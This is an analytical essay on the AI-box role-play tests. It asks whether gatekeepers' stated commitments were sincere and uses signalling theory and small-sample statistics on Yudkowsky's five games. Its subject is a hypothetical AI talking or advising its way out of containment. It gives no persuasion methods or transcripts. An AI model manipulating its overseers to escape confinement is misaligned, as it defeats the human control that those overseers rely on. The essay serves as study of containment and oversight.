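# Can a gatekeeper's stated commitment be taken at face value in role-played AI containment tests?

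## The AI-box test and the doubt about its gatekeepers

An AI-box test is a role-played conversation between two people. The AI player acts as an artificial intelligence sealed inside a computer and tries, by text alone, to persuade the gatekeeper to let it out. Only the gatekeeper can release it. The test ends in a release if the gatekeeper knowingly frees the AI, and in a refusal if time runs out first.

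The test is interesting mostly because gatekeepers usually say beforehand that nothing could persuade them, so a release looks like evidence that people make poor guards for a dangerous machine. But the test involves no real AI, and the participant's stakes differ from the character's. The in-role stakes, meaning what the character would gain or lose, may include the fate of humanity. The outside stakes, meaning what the participant really gains or loses, were ten or twenty dollars and some standing on a mailing list in the first two games. A gatekeeper might therefore refuse for the money, release the AI out of curiosity, or do either for the sake of a reputation.

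### The dispute behind the test

Proposals to confine an advanced AI are older than the AI-box test. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) credited the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler with the view that people could hold superhuman machines behind rules or physical barriers and still use their results safely. Vinge thought confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked his readers to imagine themselves shut in a house, with limited data access to the outside and with masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He had little doubt that, over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally open the door. Vinge's prisoner escapes because the masters act on the advice. The argument of 2002 was about a separate question, whether a prisoner could persuade a guard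 who had firmly resolved to refuse.

Eliezer Yudkowsky was then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small organisation concerned with the safety of advanced AI. On 6 July 2002 he wrote to the Extropians list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change. *AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002) opens with a dialogue he evidently expected readers to recognise. One speaker proposes keeping an AI on sealed hardware with a single channel to the programmers. The other replies that a "transhuman" AI, one well beyond human intelligence, would simply convince the programmers to let it out. The first speaker cannot see how talk alone could persuade someone who did not want to release it, and the second answers that the AI would make him want to. The first insists that there is no chance of this, that he can always say no, and that he cannot imagine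 any words that would change this. The second speaker then offers to play the AI in a private chat of at least two hours and to pay $10 if he fails.

Yudkowsky had by then played the AI twice, against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July, and both had let him out. A list member, Michael Wiik, called the idea ridiculous and asked what such games could prove. Yudkowsky answered in the thread *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (2002) that people kept telling him they could not imagine being persuaded, and that the point was to show they were wrong.

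The test is therefore a search for counterexamples. It doesn't need a large sample, because one release by a truly committed person refutes the claim that commitment makes a person safe. But a release counts as a counterexample only if the gatekeeper actually held the belief they claimed to hold.

### What the rules do to a result

Yudkowsky did not write his rules down until after the second game. The first two games, with Russell and McFadzean, required only secrecy and a minimum of two hours, though Yudkowsky states on his rules page that he voluntarily followed the restrictions on the AI player. He wished he had thought of the gatekeeper's rules sooner. The full set therefore describes how later tests should run, and not all of it can be assumed to apply to the first two.

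Under these rules the gatekeeper must actually talk to the AI player for the agreed minimum, for which Yudkowsky recommends at least two hours. The gatekeeper may not turn away to listen to classical music, or threaten to destroy the hardware at the first plea for freedom. A gatekeeper who refuses to release the AI has therefore sat through some real argument, but was also denied the defence a sensible guard might try first, which is to end the conversation. The AI player may continue past the minimum for as long as the gatekeeper will listen, and Yudkowsky recalled in the thread that McFadzean's session ran to about four hours. A gatekeeper who stays past the minimum could have closed the chat and collected the money. The outcome alone doesn't show whether he stayed because he was enjoying himself, for example, or because he was already wavering.

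The gatekeeper also has sole power over release. Within the story, the character has both the authority and the physical means to free the AI. There is no committee, and the participant may not consult friends. This isolates one person's resolve, which is what the dispute was about. But it removes much of what would strengthen that resolve in practice, since a character with full authority betrays no employer and breaks no law by opening the box. The AI player writes part of the story, supplying the results of any check the gatekeeper runs on the AI and, if he likes, the history of how the AI came to exist. The gatekeeper is free not to care about any of it, but the AI player still partly controls the in-role stakes and wants them to look small.

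The only real material stake Yudkowsky allowed was the handicap, a sum the AI player pays the gatekeeper for refusing to release the AI. It was $10 for Russell and $20 for McFadzean. The AI player may promise the gatekeeper's character anything, but may not offer the person playing that character anything or make real threats. Greed therefore cannot explain a release, because a gatekeeper who releases the AI forfeits the handicap. He must have had a reason worth more to him than that sum, but when the sum is $10, the reason might be an evening's entertainment or a wish to see the world take AI risk more seriously.

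Yudkowsky later described the stakes differently. In a footnote to *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares, he says he bet $0 against the gatekeeper's $20, and that the gatekeeper lost and paid. On the 2002 page, the AI player pays after a refusal and nobody pays after a release. The earlier account is safer to follow because it dates from the month of the second game. In both versions, a release leaves the gatekeeper $20 worse off than a refusal, though paying with one's own money may well feel different from missing a prize.

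A release counts only if the gatekeeper chooses it. Tricking someone into typing the words "You are out" does not win the game, and neither does slipping a dangerous blueprint past a gatekeeper who means to keep the AI in. But only the gatekeeper can confirm that he made this choice, since the proof is a message in which he announces it. *About the AI Box Experiment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the game establishes only that Yudkowsky can persuade someone to post such a message. Yudkowsky had met a version of this worry in 2002, when Wiik asked what would stop the AI player from lying about the rules. He answered that the gatekeeper has the final say on what breaks the rules, so the AI player cannot cheat without the gatekeeper's consent, and that winning this consent "shows something in itself". That addresses a dishonest AI player, but it does much less to address a gatekeeper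 who consents for reasons of his own, and an outsider would want to know those reasons.

Refusing, by contrast, is easy. The gatekeeper may argue logically or illogically, decline to be convinced, or drop out of character. This freedom makes a release more striking, since the rules never force one, but it also makes a refusal harder to interpret. A participant who refuses because he remembers that he is chatting with a man who will owe him $10 if he keeps refusing has shown nothing about how he would treat a real AI. The gatekeeper does have a duty to stay engaged, but readers commenting on *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment*, an essay about who should guard a confined AI, disagreed over whether typing "no" to everything satisfies it.

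The rules also require secrecy: both parties may reveal only the outcome unless both consent to more. Yudkowsky told the list that he did not want people reading a transcript and deciding that they would have held out. He thought that if they did not know what had happened to the gatekeeper, they would find it harder to convince themselves that it could not happen to them. He also wanted to spare both sides embarrassment over trickery or obstinacy. Secrecy is a clever way to unsettle overconfident people, but it weakens the test as evidence, because the transcript is the most likely place to see whether the gatekeeper had a commitment that gave way or never had one. It also gives the gatekeeper somewhat less to lose outside the game, since one who gives in never has to show anyone the argument that succeeded. The result can still affect reputations to some extent, because the outcome is public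 and Yudkowsky suggested that the parties announce the test and the handicap on a public forum in advance.

### Who could play, and at what

Yudkowsky's policy at the time was to play only people who advocated boxing as a way to contain transhuman AI and who said they could not imagine how even such an AI would persuade them. This restricted the test to people who held the view it was meant to challenge, and someone who has argued for boxing in public has a position to defend. But the second condition required only a statement, and anyone curious enough to want a game had a reason to make it, whether or not it was true. The policy also invites self-selection bias, since debaters on a futurist mailing list may not be representative of the people who would guard a real AI. Anyone who volunteered after July 2002 could also read what Yudkowsky hoped to show. Psychologists use the term "demand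 characteristics" for cues that tell participants what a study expects of them.

Yudkowsky nonetheless insisted that he was not running a role-playing game. In the same thread (2002), the neuroscientist and futurist Anders Sandberg had suggested treating the test as one, with a setting that would strengthen the motive to keep the AI in, and perhaps a committee of gatekeepers. Sandberg considered trying it on his own gaming group but feared it might be too easy, because they had just accepted a proposal from a posthuman with a bad reputation. Yudkowsky asked him to label any such results as role-play. He wrote that both sides in a game should have a fair chance of winning, whereas in the experiment a hopeless position for the AI player would have been a perfectly good answer. Sandberg disagreed, replying that good role-playing needs no winners or losers and is interesting because it shows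 what happens when different agendas collide.

Sandberg's point is more troubling for anyone interpreting a release, because Yudkowsky's distinction clarifies what the organiser is trying to learn but not what the gatekeeper is thinking. A gatekeeper who enters into the fiction may open the box because the character would, or because it makes a better story, and sincerely report having done so voluntarily. The kind of setting Sandberg proposed might give the character a stronger motive to hold out, but it could also draw the gatekeeper further into the story. Yudkowsky sometimes used the word "experiment", but he described the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence" and left readers to decide whether that is better than none.

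### Finney's objection

Hal Finney, a cryptographer and regular on the list, gave the sharpest early statement of the doubt in the thread on 8 July 2002. He called the games fascinating and said he would never have believed that two hours of talk could move people who seemed so firmly committed. Then he wondered whether they had been committed. The gatekeepers had *said* they were (his emphasis), but he asked what their "motivation, or simulated motivation" was for keeping the AI in, and what they imagined would happen if they changed their minds.

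Finney was asking how strong the gatekeepers' commitment was and what it consisted of, neither of which outsiders knew. The content may matter more. A gatekeeper who keeps the AI in because he believes its release would kill everyone has a reason that the AI must rebut. One who is only following the game's instructions may drop them once the conversation offers something more interesting.

Finney's remedy was a public conversation with the gatekeeper before the test. Third parties would put these questions and suggest further reasons for keeping the AI in, and anyone could read the transcript. A change of mind after that would be much more impressive. Yudkowsky replied the same afternoon that this was a very interesting point and that he would suggest it the next time he set up a test. He also added the recommendation to the rules page. The proposal has the merit of keeping the game itself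 secret. It would also put reasons on record and make a release more embarrassing, which raises the outside stakes a little. But it would still yield only more statements from a person with an audience and a strong incentive to sound resolute.

### Sincerity, accuracy and transfer

Finney asked whether the gatekeepers were "really that committed", and the phrase covers several different doubts. One is whether the gatekeeper believed the statement of commitment when making it. A history of arguing for boxing, or good answers under questioning, would be evidence of sincerity, while an obvious wish to play would count against it.

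A sincere gatekeeper can still be wrong about what he will do. The confident speaker in Yudkowsky's dialogue says that there is no chance of his being persuaded, that he can always say no, and that he cannot imagine what would change his mind. Only the first of these claims is a prediction. The second can be true even of a gatekeeper who releases the AI, since he could have said no throughout. The third describes only what he can imagine now, so it can be true an hour before he opens the box. Hypothetical bias is researchers' term for the gap between what people say they would choose and what they choose when the choice has real consequences. The AI-box test is poorly suited to measuring this gap, because the choice made inside the test has hardly any consequences either.

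The remaining question is whether the commitment would hold with a real AI. Finney assumed that a superintelligence would be far more persuasive than Yudkowsky. If so, a refusal in a game gives little assurance that a gatekeeper would refuse a real AI. Others doubted that a release in a game shows a real AI would be released. Colin Hales, another participant in the 2002 thread, found the scenario "nice as a game but flawed as a potential real situation", partly because an AI that understood its jailer well enough to argue its way out would never have been in the box. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but replied that people would keep proposing bigger and better boxes, all of which are moot if humans cannot keep the AI in.

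*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* notes that prison guards seldom release prisoners, even prisoners cleverer than themselves. It attributes the releases in AI-box tests to the choice of gatekeepers, who think a lot about strange AI scenarios and are unusually willing to change their minds when they hear an argument. One commenter offered a simpler explanation, that a guard who frees a prisoner is almost certain to suffer for it. Another pointed out that someone who released a real AI could suffer too, and that the AI player controls the backstory and can remove the punishment from it. If the commenters are right, gatekeepers in these games may give in more easily than a guard who risks losing a job and going to prison.

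The test also leaves out an escape route that Vinge described in 1993, in which the AI gets out through output that people act on. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book argues that an AI is useful only if somebody acts on what it produces, often without fully understanding it, and that developers now connect their systems to the internet anyway. Under the 2002 rules, a gatekeeper who accepts a dangerous blueprint still wins by refusing to release the AI. Outside the game, the AI could escape through that blueprint even if the gatekeeper kept the commitment to the letter.

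## What a statement, a release and a refusal can reveal in theory

Finney wanted to know what motive a gatekeeper had for keeping the AI in. Most gatekeepers probably have several motives, some from the story and some from their own lives, and the outcome depends on how these add up. A small model can keep these motives separate, but it is not a theory of persuasion, since outsiders can observe almost none of its quantities.

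### A model of the gatekeeper's choice

Suppose that a gatekeeper releases the AI when

wA + C > S + R

A is the strength of the case for release within the story, minus the dangers the story attaches to release, so it is negative when the character has better reasons to refuse. The weight w is how much the player cares about those reasons, from 0 for someone who ignores the character's world to 1 for someone who treats it as real. C is curiosity or a wish to see the AI player succeed. The terms against release are S, the money the gatekeeper loses by releasing the AI, and R, the loss of reputation. Every term except w is measured in dollars, as the amount the gatekeeper would pay to gain or avoid it.

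Someone who knows only the outcome knows only which side of the inequality was larger. Five invented gatekeepers show how little that is.

| Gatekeeper | w | A | C | S | R | wA + C | S + R | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuaded by the argument | 1 | 50 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 50 | 30 | Release |
| Curious to see the AI player win | 0.1 | 50 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 45 | 30 | Release |
| Unmoved by a weak case | 1 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 30 | Refusal |
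| Indifferent to the story | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 30 | Refusal |
| Held back by a large deposit | 1 | 400 | 0 | 500 | 10 | 400 | 510 | Refusal |

The two releases look identical to an outside observer, but the AI's case was decisive in only one of them. The gatekeeper with the $500 deposit found the AI's case eight times as strong as the persuaded gatekeeper did, and still refused to release the AI.

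A release sets a lower bound on wA + C, and a refusal sets an upper bound. When the outside stakes are $30, a release means that the pull towards release was worth more than $30 to the gatekeeper, and an entertaining evening might be worth that. At $510, curiosity alone would rarely be enough. But a refusal at $510 means only that the pull was worth less than $510, and the gatekeeper may still have thought the AI was right. Higher stakes therefore make releases more informative and refusals less so. If a gatekeeper's w is zero, his refusal reveals nothing about the argument's strength at any stake, because he never weighed the argument.

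In this notation, a gatekeeper who says "nothing could persuade me" predicts that wA + C will stay below S + R whatever the AI player types. He may believe this because he is sure that no argument could make A large, which is the belief Yudkowsky wanted to test. He may also believe it because he plans to give the story no weight, or because he cannot afford to lose the money. Even if his statement is truthful, it does not show which of these reasons he has.

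### What the words are worth alone

A person can state a commitment without giving anything up or being bound by it, and nobody can verify it in advance. Economists call such messages cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that these messages can still be informative, because a speaker who wants the listener to choose well has no reason to lie. In their example, a job applicant, Sally, knows whether her ability is high or low, but the employer does not. If Sally would enjoy the demanding job with high ability but be miserable in it with low ability, she tells the truth and the employer can believe her. Farrell and Rabin then change one payoff so that Sally wants the demanding job whatever her ability. She now claims high ability in either case, so the claim carries no information.

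A volunteer for an AI-box test is closer to the Sally who wants the demanding job regardless, because Yudkowsky required a statement of commitment from anyone who wanted to take part. Curious people therefore had the same reason to make the statement as resolved people.

Farrell and Rabin also give two tests for statements about the speaker's intentions. A statement is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if being believed gives the speaker a reason to carry it out. "I'm off to Eatery 2", said to a friend the speaker hopes to dine with, passes both tests, since the friend will now go there and the speaker will want to follow. "Nothing could persuade me" is not self-signalling, because the curious volunteer also gains if the organiser believes it. It is self-committing only weakly, because once the organiser believes it,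 the game goes ahead and the gatekeeper has no more reason to refuse than before, unless other people will hold him to his word.

But interests need not conflict completely. Some volunteers want the test to be meaningful and would be sorry to mislead anyone. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a speaker whose interests partly match the listener's. In equilibrium, the speaker reveals only a range containing the truth, and under some further assumptions communication can be more informative when their preferences are closer.

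In an invented example, volunteers' resolve is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each wants the organiser to think him 0.1 more resolved than he is. Exact reports become uninformative, because everyone adds 0.1, the organiser learns to subtract it, and the volunteers then add more. The organiser can still learn something from two vague messages, if volunteers below 0.3 say "I might give in" and those above it say "nothing could persuade me". He then estimates each group's resolve at its average, 0.15 or 0.65. A volunteer at exactly 0.3 would like an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so nobody gains by switching messages. But "nothing could persuade me" now means only that the speaker is not in the bottom 30%. If volunteers want to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, even two messages no longer work, and the organiser learns nothing.

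People also dislike lying. Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* adds this dislike to the theory, which had mostly assumed either that speakers cannot lie or that they lose nothing by lying. The dislike would keep some curious volunteers from making the statement, so the statement carries a little information after all. But it probably deters few of them, because a volunteer who has not yet heard the argument can honestly say that he cannot imagine it.

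### Costly signals

An organiser who wants more than words can ask for something costly, but cost alone is not enough. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed that a signal can separate good applicants from bad ones only if it costs the good ones less. In his example, workers are worth either 1 or 2 to an employer. An amount y of education costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2. The employer pays 2 to workers with at least y* of education and 1 to the rest. If y* lies between 1 and 2, the less productive workers skip education, because 2 − y* is less than the 1 they can earn without it. The more productive workers get y*, because 2 − y*/2 is more than 1. The employer can then tell the two groups apart, even though education does not make anyone more productive. If education cost both groups the same, everyone might still get it, and the employer would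 learn nothing.

A deposit that the gatekeeper forfeits only by releasing the AI appears to meet Spence's condition. With a $500 deposit, a gatekeeper who expects to give in 5% of the time has an expected loss of $25, and one who expects to give in 40% of the time has an expected loss of $200. If each values the game at $50, only the more resolved one will put down the deposit. The same would be true of any deposit between $125 and $1,000. Spence counts psychological costs as well as money, so a public promise can work in the same way, because someone who expects to break it has more to lose by making it.

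A fee that the gatekeeper owes whatever happens does not separate resolute gatekeepers from irresolute ones, because both lose the same amount. The theoretical literature calls this burning money, and Kartik's *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* contrasts it with Spence's signals for this reason. A fee may even attract the wrong people, because someone may offer a large sum out of strong curiosity as easily as out of strong resolve. Tuxedage, a pseudonymous AI player who chose opponents by the size of their bids, played one game for $300, with $750 due if the AI won.

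Deposits can select the wrong volunteers too. Someone who sincerely but wrongly expects to refuse will think the money is safe and pay it happily, so a deposit tests sincerity more than self-knowledge. It will also turn away some resolved people who lack the cash or distrust the arrangement. In *AI box experiment are people still interested*, a LessWrong post looking for an opponent, the AI player thought both sides had enough incentive to play well without money, and was "very reluctant to send money to strangers on the internet".

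### Binding commitment

Spence's signals reveal what a person is already like, whereas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) considers promises that change what a person has reason to do. Schelling imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but hopes to pay $16,000. Simply saying he will go no higher is unconvincing, because he would still gain by paying $19,000 and the seller may know it. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with someone else, under which he loses $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. His claim is then true, because a price of $17,000 would cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him.

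Schelling thought that words could also bind a speaker in a culture where everyone treats "cross my heart" as final, or where retreating would do intolerable damage to the speaker's reputation. Reputation binds only if both the original position and the final outcome become known. An AI-box test partly meets this condition if the players announce it beforehand and publish the result. But the conversation stays secret, which allows what Schelling calls casuistry, reinterpreting a commitment so that a retreat seems consistent with it. A gatekeeper who said that nothing could persuade him may decide that he meant dangerous AIs and that this one is safe, and no outsider can examine his reasoning.

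Schelling also noticed a weakness in the house buyer's bet, since the seller can pay the other bettor to cancel it. An AI player might similarly offer to refund the deposit, but Yudkowsky's ban on real-world inducements rules that out.

A commitment that bound the gatekeeper completely would defeat the purpose of the test. Schelling gives the example of a time lock on a bank vault, which protects the money because the staff cannot open it even under threat. That the vault stays shut is therefore no evidence of how well the staff resist threats. Similarly, a gatekeeper who would be ruined by a release might be an excellent guard, but his refusal would be very weak evidence of how persuasive the AI's arguments are.

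### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of 2,000 volunteers are resolved and half are merely curious. If 90% of the resolved volunteers and 70% of the curious ones say "nothing could persuade me", the statement comes from 900 resolved people and 700 curious ones. The share who are resolved is therefore about 56% among those who say it, compared with 50% among all volunteers.

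Suppose the organiser now asks each volunteer to put $500 in escrow, which the gatekeeper loses if they release the AI. If 60% of the resolved volunteers and 10% of the curious ones agree, 600 resolved and 100 curious volunteers remain, so 86% of those left are resolved. Suppose also that resolved gatekeepers release the AI in 5% of games and curious ones in 40%, with or without the deposit.

| | Statement only | $500 in escrow |
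|---|---|---|
| Resolved gatekeepers | 900 | 600 |
| Curious gatekeepers | 700 | 100 |
| Releases by resolved gatekeepers | 45 | 30 |
| Releases by curious gatekeepers | 280 | 40 |
| Chance that a release came from a resolved gatekeeper | 14% | 43% |
| Chance that a refusal came from a resolved gatekeeper | 67% | 90% |

Even after the deposit, a release is more likely to have come from a curious gatekeeper than a resolved one. By Bayes' theorem, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds that a gatekeeper is resolved by the rate at which resolved people produce it divided by the rate at which curious people do. The statement multiplies the odds by 9/7 and the deposit by 6, but a release multiplies them by 1/8. Starting from even odds, resolved people would have to meet an entry requirement more than eight times as often as curious people for a release to have probably come from someone resolved.

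But Yudkowsky needed only one genuine counterexample, and several releases are stronger evidence than one that he found it. If the games are independent, there is a 26% chance that at least one gatekeeper was resolved when two release the AI after bare statements, and a 67% chance when they do so after deposits.

### When money changes behaviour

A $500 deposit would probably lower release rates. In the model, it adds 500 to S, which prevents any release where the gatekeeper's motive was too weak to cover the extra cost. Most releases out of curiosity would probably disappear. Suppose that the release rate falls from 40% to 8% among curious gatekeepers, but only from 5% to 4% among resolved ones, because the few who gave in had found the AI's case overwhelming. The 700 games then produce 24 releases by resolved gatekeepers and 8 by curious ones, and the chance that a release came from a resolved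 gatekeeper rises from 43% to 75%.

The change could also go the other way. Few people would give up $500 because of a fictional character's reasons, however good. If w is low among the resolved gatekeepers, their release rate might fall to 1%. The curious gatekeepers who accepted the deposit may be unusually keen to see the AI player win, and might still release in 20% of games. Resolved gatekeepers would then account for 6 releases and curious ones for 20, and the chance would drop to 23%.

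A deposit therefore changes who plays, which is a selection effect, and separately changes how those people behave. In the invented example, gatekeepers who only made the statement release the AI in 20% of games. If the organiser asked for deposits but unexpectedly returned them all before play began, the release rate would be 10%, only because fewer curious people were playing. If the organiser kept the deposits and the two groups' rates became 4% and 8%, the overall rate would be just under 5%. About two-thirds of the drop from 20% to 5% would then be due to selection, but an observer who compared only those two figures might attribute all of it to people resisting better when they have something to lose.

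The deposit's effect on behaviour also weakens its effect on who volunteers. A curious volunteer who mainly wants to see the conversation can pay the deposit, talk for two hours, refuse to release the AI and get his money back. The expected loss of $200 that was supposed to deter him assumed that he would release the AI as often as before. The deposit therefore deters people who doubt themselves or want the AI player to win, but not people who are content to watch.

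Money may alter the other terms of the model too. *Experimental methods revisiting* argues that small payments can undermine people's own interest in a task, and that large ones can make them perform worse under pressure. A small bet might lower w by turning a moral dilemma into a contest over $20, and a large one might leave the gatekeeper too anxious to follow the argument.

### Do outside stakes make a test more realistic?

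People who have played or followed these games disagree about whether a bet makes them more realistic. Some think it makes them less so. The gatekeeper's character might come to believe that releasing the AI is right, and would then have no reason to refuse, but a player with money on the outcome still would. On this view, a game without stakes is the most realistic kind, provided the gatekeeper can pretend he is really there.

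Most of the argument depends on that proviso. If w is 1 and C, S and R are all zero, the gatekeeper releases the AI exactly when A is positive, which is when he thinks release is right within the story. A bet of $500 would make him refuse whenever A is between 0 and 500, so the objection to betting is sound for a player like this. But removing the bet doesn't make other players like him. A player with a w of 0.1 and $40 worth of curiosity, with no money at stake, will release the AI unless the case against release is worth at least $400 to his character. He would free an AI that a real guard would have strong reasons to contain. The real guard's S and R also wouldn't be zero if he could lose his job or his freedom for letting the AI out.

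The other side complains that a game without stakes leaves out the fear of a real guard, who would know that a mistake might be catastrophic. Giving the character a great deal to lose does not give the player anything to lose. In the model, this is a complaint about w, because the dangers in the story are part of A and a player who gives the story little weight hardly feels them. Money is an imperfect remedy because a deposit imitates punishment better than it imitates fear. Losing it hurts equally whether the AI would have been harmless or murderous, but a guard's fear would fade as he came to believe that the AI was safe.

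Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk who had been the gatekeeper in one of Yudkowsky's later games, agreed that real stakes would differ from those in a game, but thought that the reasons for releasing an AI would become real along with the reasons against. For example, an actual AI might have a cure for a disease, which a person playing an AI can only claim to have. Shulman still supported some forms of confinement as a precaution that takes few resources, and considered the games only slight evidence against confinement.

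The model supports Shulman's point, because moving from a game to reality raises w, which magnifies A whether it is positive or negative. Suppose three players, Ann, Ben and Cara, each have a w of 0.05 and outside stakes of $30. As real guards, they would have a w of 1 and face a penalty worth $300. Ann thinks the case for release is worth $400. In the game this counts for only $20, so she refuses, but as a real guard she would release the AI. Ben thinks the balance of reasons is $400 against release, and he refuses in both settings. Cara agrees with Ben about the reasons but has $60 worth of curiosity. She releases the AI in the game, where her curiosity exceeds the combined $50 from her reasons and the stakes, but she would refuse if it were real. Anyone who saw only the game results would trust Ann and worry about Cara.

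## Yudkowsky's five games: commitment, stakes and outcome

Yudkowsky played the AI in five games, winning the first three and losing the last two. He announced and documented the two games of 2002, but described the other three in one paragraph of his October 2008 essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* Shulman and others later named the gatekeepers in an online discussion, and the results they gave match Yudkowsky's.

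| Gatekeeper | Date | Position beforehand | Money at stake | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nathan Russell | March 2002 | Found it hard to imagine words that would overturn a firm resolution | $10, from Yudkowsky to Russell after a refusal | Release |
| David McFadzean | July 2002 | Convinced that nothing Yudkowsky said would work | $20, from Yudkowsky to McFadzean after a refusal | Release |
| Carl Shulman | Between July 2002 and October 2008 | Curious, not convinced, in Yudkowsky's judgement | Thousands of dollars, from Shulman to Yudkowsky after a release | Release |
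| Russell Wallace | Between July 2002 and October 2008 | The same | Thousands of dollars, from Wallace to Yudkowsky after a release | Refusal |
| D. Alex | Between July 2002 and October 2008 | The same | Thousands of dollars, from D. Alex to Yudkowsky after a release | Refusal |

The sums in the last three games are uncertain. Yudkowsky gives one figure, an offer of $5,000. Shulman thought the outside stakes were more than a hundred times larger than in the first two games, which would put them above $1,000 or $2,000. Russell and McFadzean had stood to gain a small sum by refusing to release the AI, but the later gatekeepers risked losing a large one if they released it. Yudkowsky first checked that these later gatekeepers could afford the loss.

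### What Russell and McFadzean said

The conversations are secret, but in 2008 Yudkowsky repeated what the first two gatekeepers had told him beforehand. Russell found it hard to imagine "ANY possible combination of words" that would make him go against something he had really strongly resolved to believe. This was a general remark about strong resolutions, and Russell did not say that he had formed one about AI. Yudkowsky invited him to resolve to believe whatever he liked, as strongly and as far in advance as he liked, but outsiders don't know whether he did.

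McFadzean was more explicit. He said that he remembered Russell letting the AI out, that this was no proof, and that he was "still convinced there is nothing you could say to convince me". Yudkowsky then asked whether a transhuman AI could do it. After some serious thought, McFadzean answered that he couldn't imagine anything even a transhuman AI could say that would get him to release it. Yudkowsky took the bet only after this answer.

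McFadzean's case is the clearest on record. His answer about a transhuman AI was only about what he could imagine, but he had earlier predicted flatly that nothing Yudkowsky said would convince him. He made that prediction knowing that another confident gatekeeper had already given in. Four hours later he had released the AI. But if he did so because he was tired or enjoying himself, and not because he was convinced, Yudkowsky won without proving the prediction wrong.

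After this game, Finney proposed questioning gatekeepers publicly before they played, which might have shown the basis for McFadzean's conviction. Yudkowsky does not mention such questioning in his account of the three later games.

### Why the later gatekeepers played

Yudkowsky writes that after the first games people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. They "didn't seem sincerely convinced" that even a transhuman AI would fail, and he thought they were just curious, but the money tempted him, so he relaxed his own selection policy. He lost two of the three games that followed, which gave him some motive to think that the people who beat him were not proper subjects. But the remark discounts his win over Shulman as much as it excuses his losses, and it reflects poorly on him.

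A comment under the essay illustrates the kind of challenger he meant. The commenter had considered putting up $2,000 against Yudkowsky's $100, but admitted they didn't quite qualify because they thought a real transhuman AI could very probably persuade them. They doubted only that Yudkowsky could do it in a "toy situation". They were ready to risk the money even though they didn't hold the belief the test was meant to challenge.

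Shulman described his own motives in much the same way. He intended to be indifferent to the stakes and wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He thought that Yudkowsky could not beat anyone with a meaningful reason outside the game to win, whether money or status. He also thought that beating Shulman had made Yudkowsky overconfident enough to accept the two games Yudkowsky lost.

In the model above, Shulman tried to set S to zero, so that a fairly modest case for release could be enough. His curiosity doesn't fully explain the release, because he could have watched the methods for two hours and then refused. Presumably something in the conversation also influenced him. He still supported boxing afterwards, so a gatekeeper can release the AI without the change of mind that Finney had assumed.

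Shulman was willing to bet against Yudkowsky in future high-stakes games, including games against people eager to boast online that they had won. He made an exception for gatekeepers who had already put their money in escrow. He did not explain why, but people may treat money they have handed over as already spent. If so, a deposit would do less to deter a gatekeeper from releasing the AI than the same sum payable afterwards.

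Yudkowsky was more optimistic. He said he would have a decent chance in a variant he had not yet tried, against a gatekeeper who believed they could keep a superhuman AI in a box, if anyone offered stakes huge enough to make him play again. Shulman doubted it. Yudkowsky was describing his ideal opponent's beliefs, while Shulman was judging opponents by what they stood to lose. A game against a gatekeeper with both a sincere belief and a large sum at risk would test both views.

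Wallace's account fits neither man's explanation very well. Shulman suspected that Wallace and D. Alex had cared more about the money than Shulman himself had. Wallace, replying to readers of the 2008 essay, wrote that he would not have signed up if the money had mattered more to him than playing properly and finding out what would happen. He said he was too immersed in the game to think about the money, and joked that he would probably have worked an earthquake into the scene before leaving the keyboard. He took the question of release seriously throughout, but wrote that "at no point was I on the verge of doing it".

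If Wallace's account of himself is right, he gave the story a lot of weight and still found the case for release inadequate, which makes his refusal unusually informative. But he was recalling his state of mind, and money can influence people even when they aren't thinking about it. For example, a person with thousands of dollars at risk might prepare more carefully and then forget the sum once the conversation begins.

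Wallace also seems to have been more committed than Yudkowsky supposed. In the same discussion he said he believed that "no possible entity could persuade me to do arbitrary things" over a text chat, provided it had only ordinary sources of information about him. He would not predict the outcome if it could run a vast number of experiments on an uploaded copy of his mind. His belief is close to the one Yudkowsky's policy required, but he stated it after he had won, and winning may have strengthened it.

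### Stakes and commitment changed together

If Yudkowsky judged the later gatekeepers correctly and Shulman is right about the power of outside motives, the stakes rose at the same point that commitment weakened. No game then combined the stronger commitment with the higher stakes, or the weaker commitment with the lower stakes.

| | Small stakes | Large stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Stated commitment that Yudkowsky accepted | 2 releases in 2 games | No games |
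| Curious, in Yudkowsky's judgement | No games | 1 release in 3 games |

The AI player won two out of two games against committed gatekeepers and one out of three against curious ones. These results equally support the claim that money helps gatekeepers resist and the claim that committed people are easier to persuade than curious ones. No statistical adjustment can separate the two explanations, because no committed gatekeeper played for thousands of dollars and no merely curious one played for $10.

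The difference is also small enough to be chance. Three releases can be distributed among five games in ten ways, and in three of those both small-stakes games end in release. Fisher's exact test, which holds the total number of releases fixed, therefore gives a one-sided p-value of 0.3, meaning that a split this favourable to the theory would occur 30% of the time if the stakes made no difference. The two-sided p-value is 0.4, because it also counts the one arrangement in which all three releases fall in the large-stakes games. Exact 95% confidence intervals for the release rate are about 16% to 100% for small stakes and about 1% to 91% for large stakes.

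If Shulman really was indifferent to the money, as his account suggests, he belongs with Russell and McFadzean. Gatekeepers then released the AI in all three games without a strong outside motive and in neither of the two games with one. Only one of the ten possible arrangements is that extreme, so p falls to 0.1. This is the smallest value that any division of five games can produce, and reaching the conventional 5% threshold would take at least six games, three of each kind.

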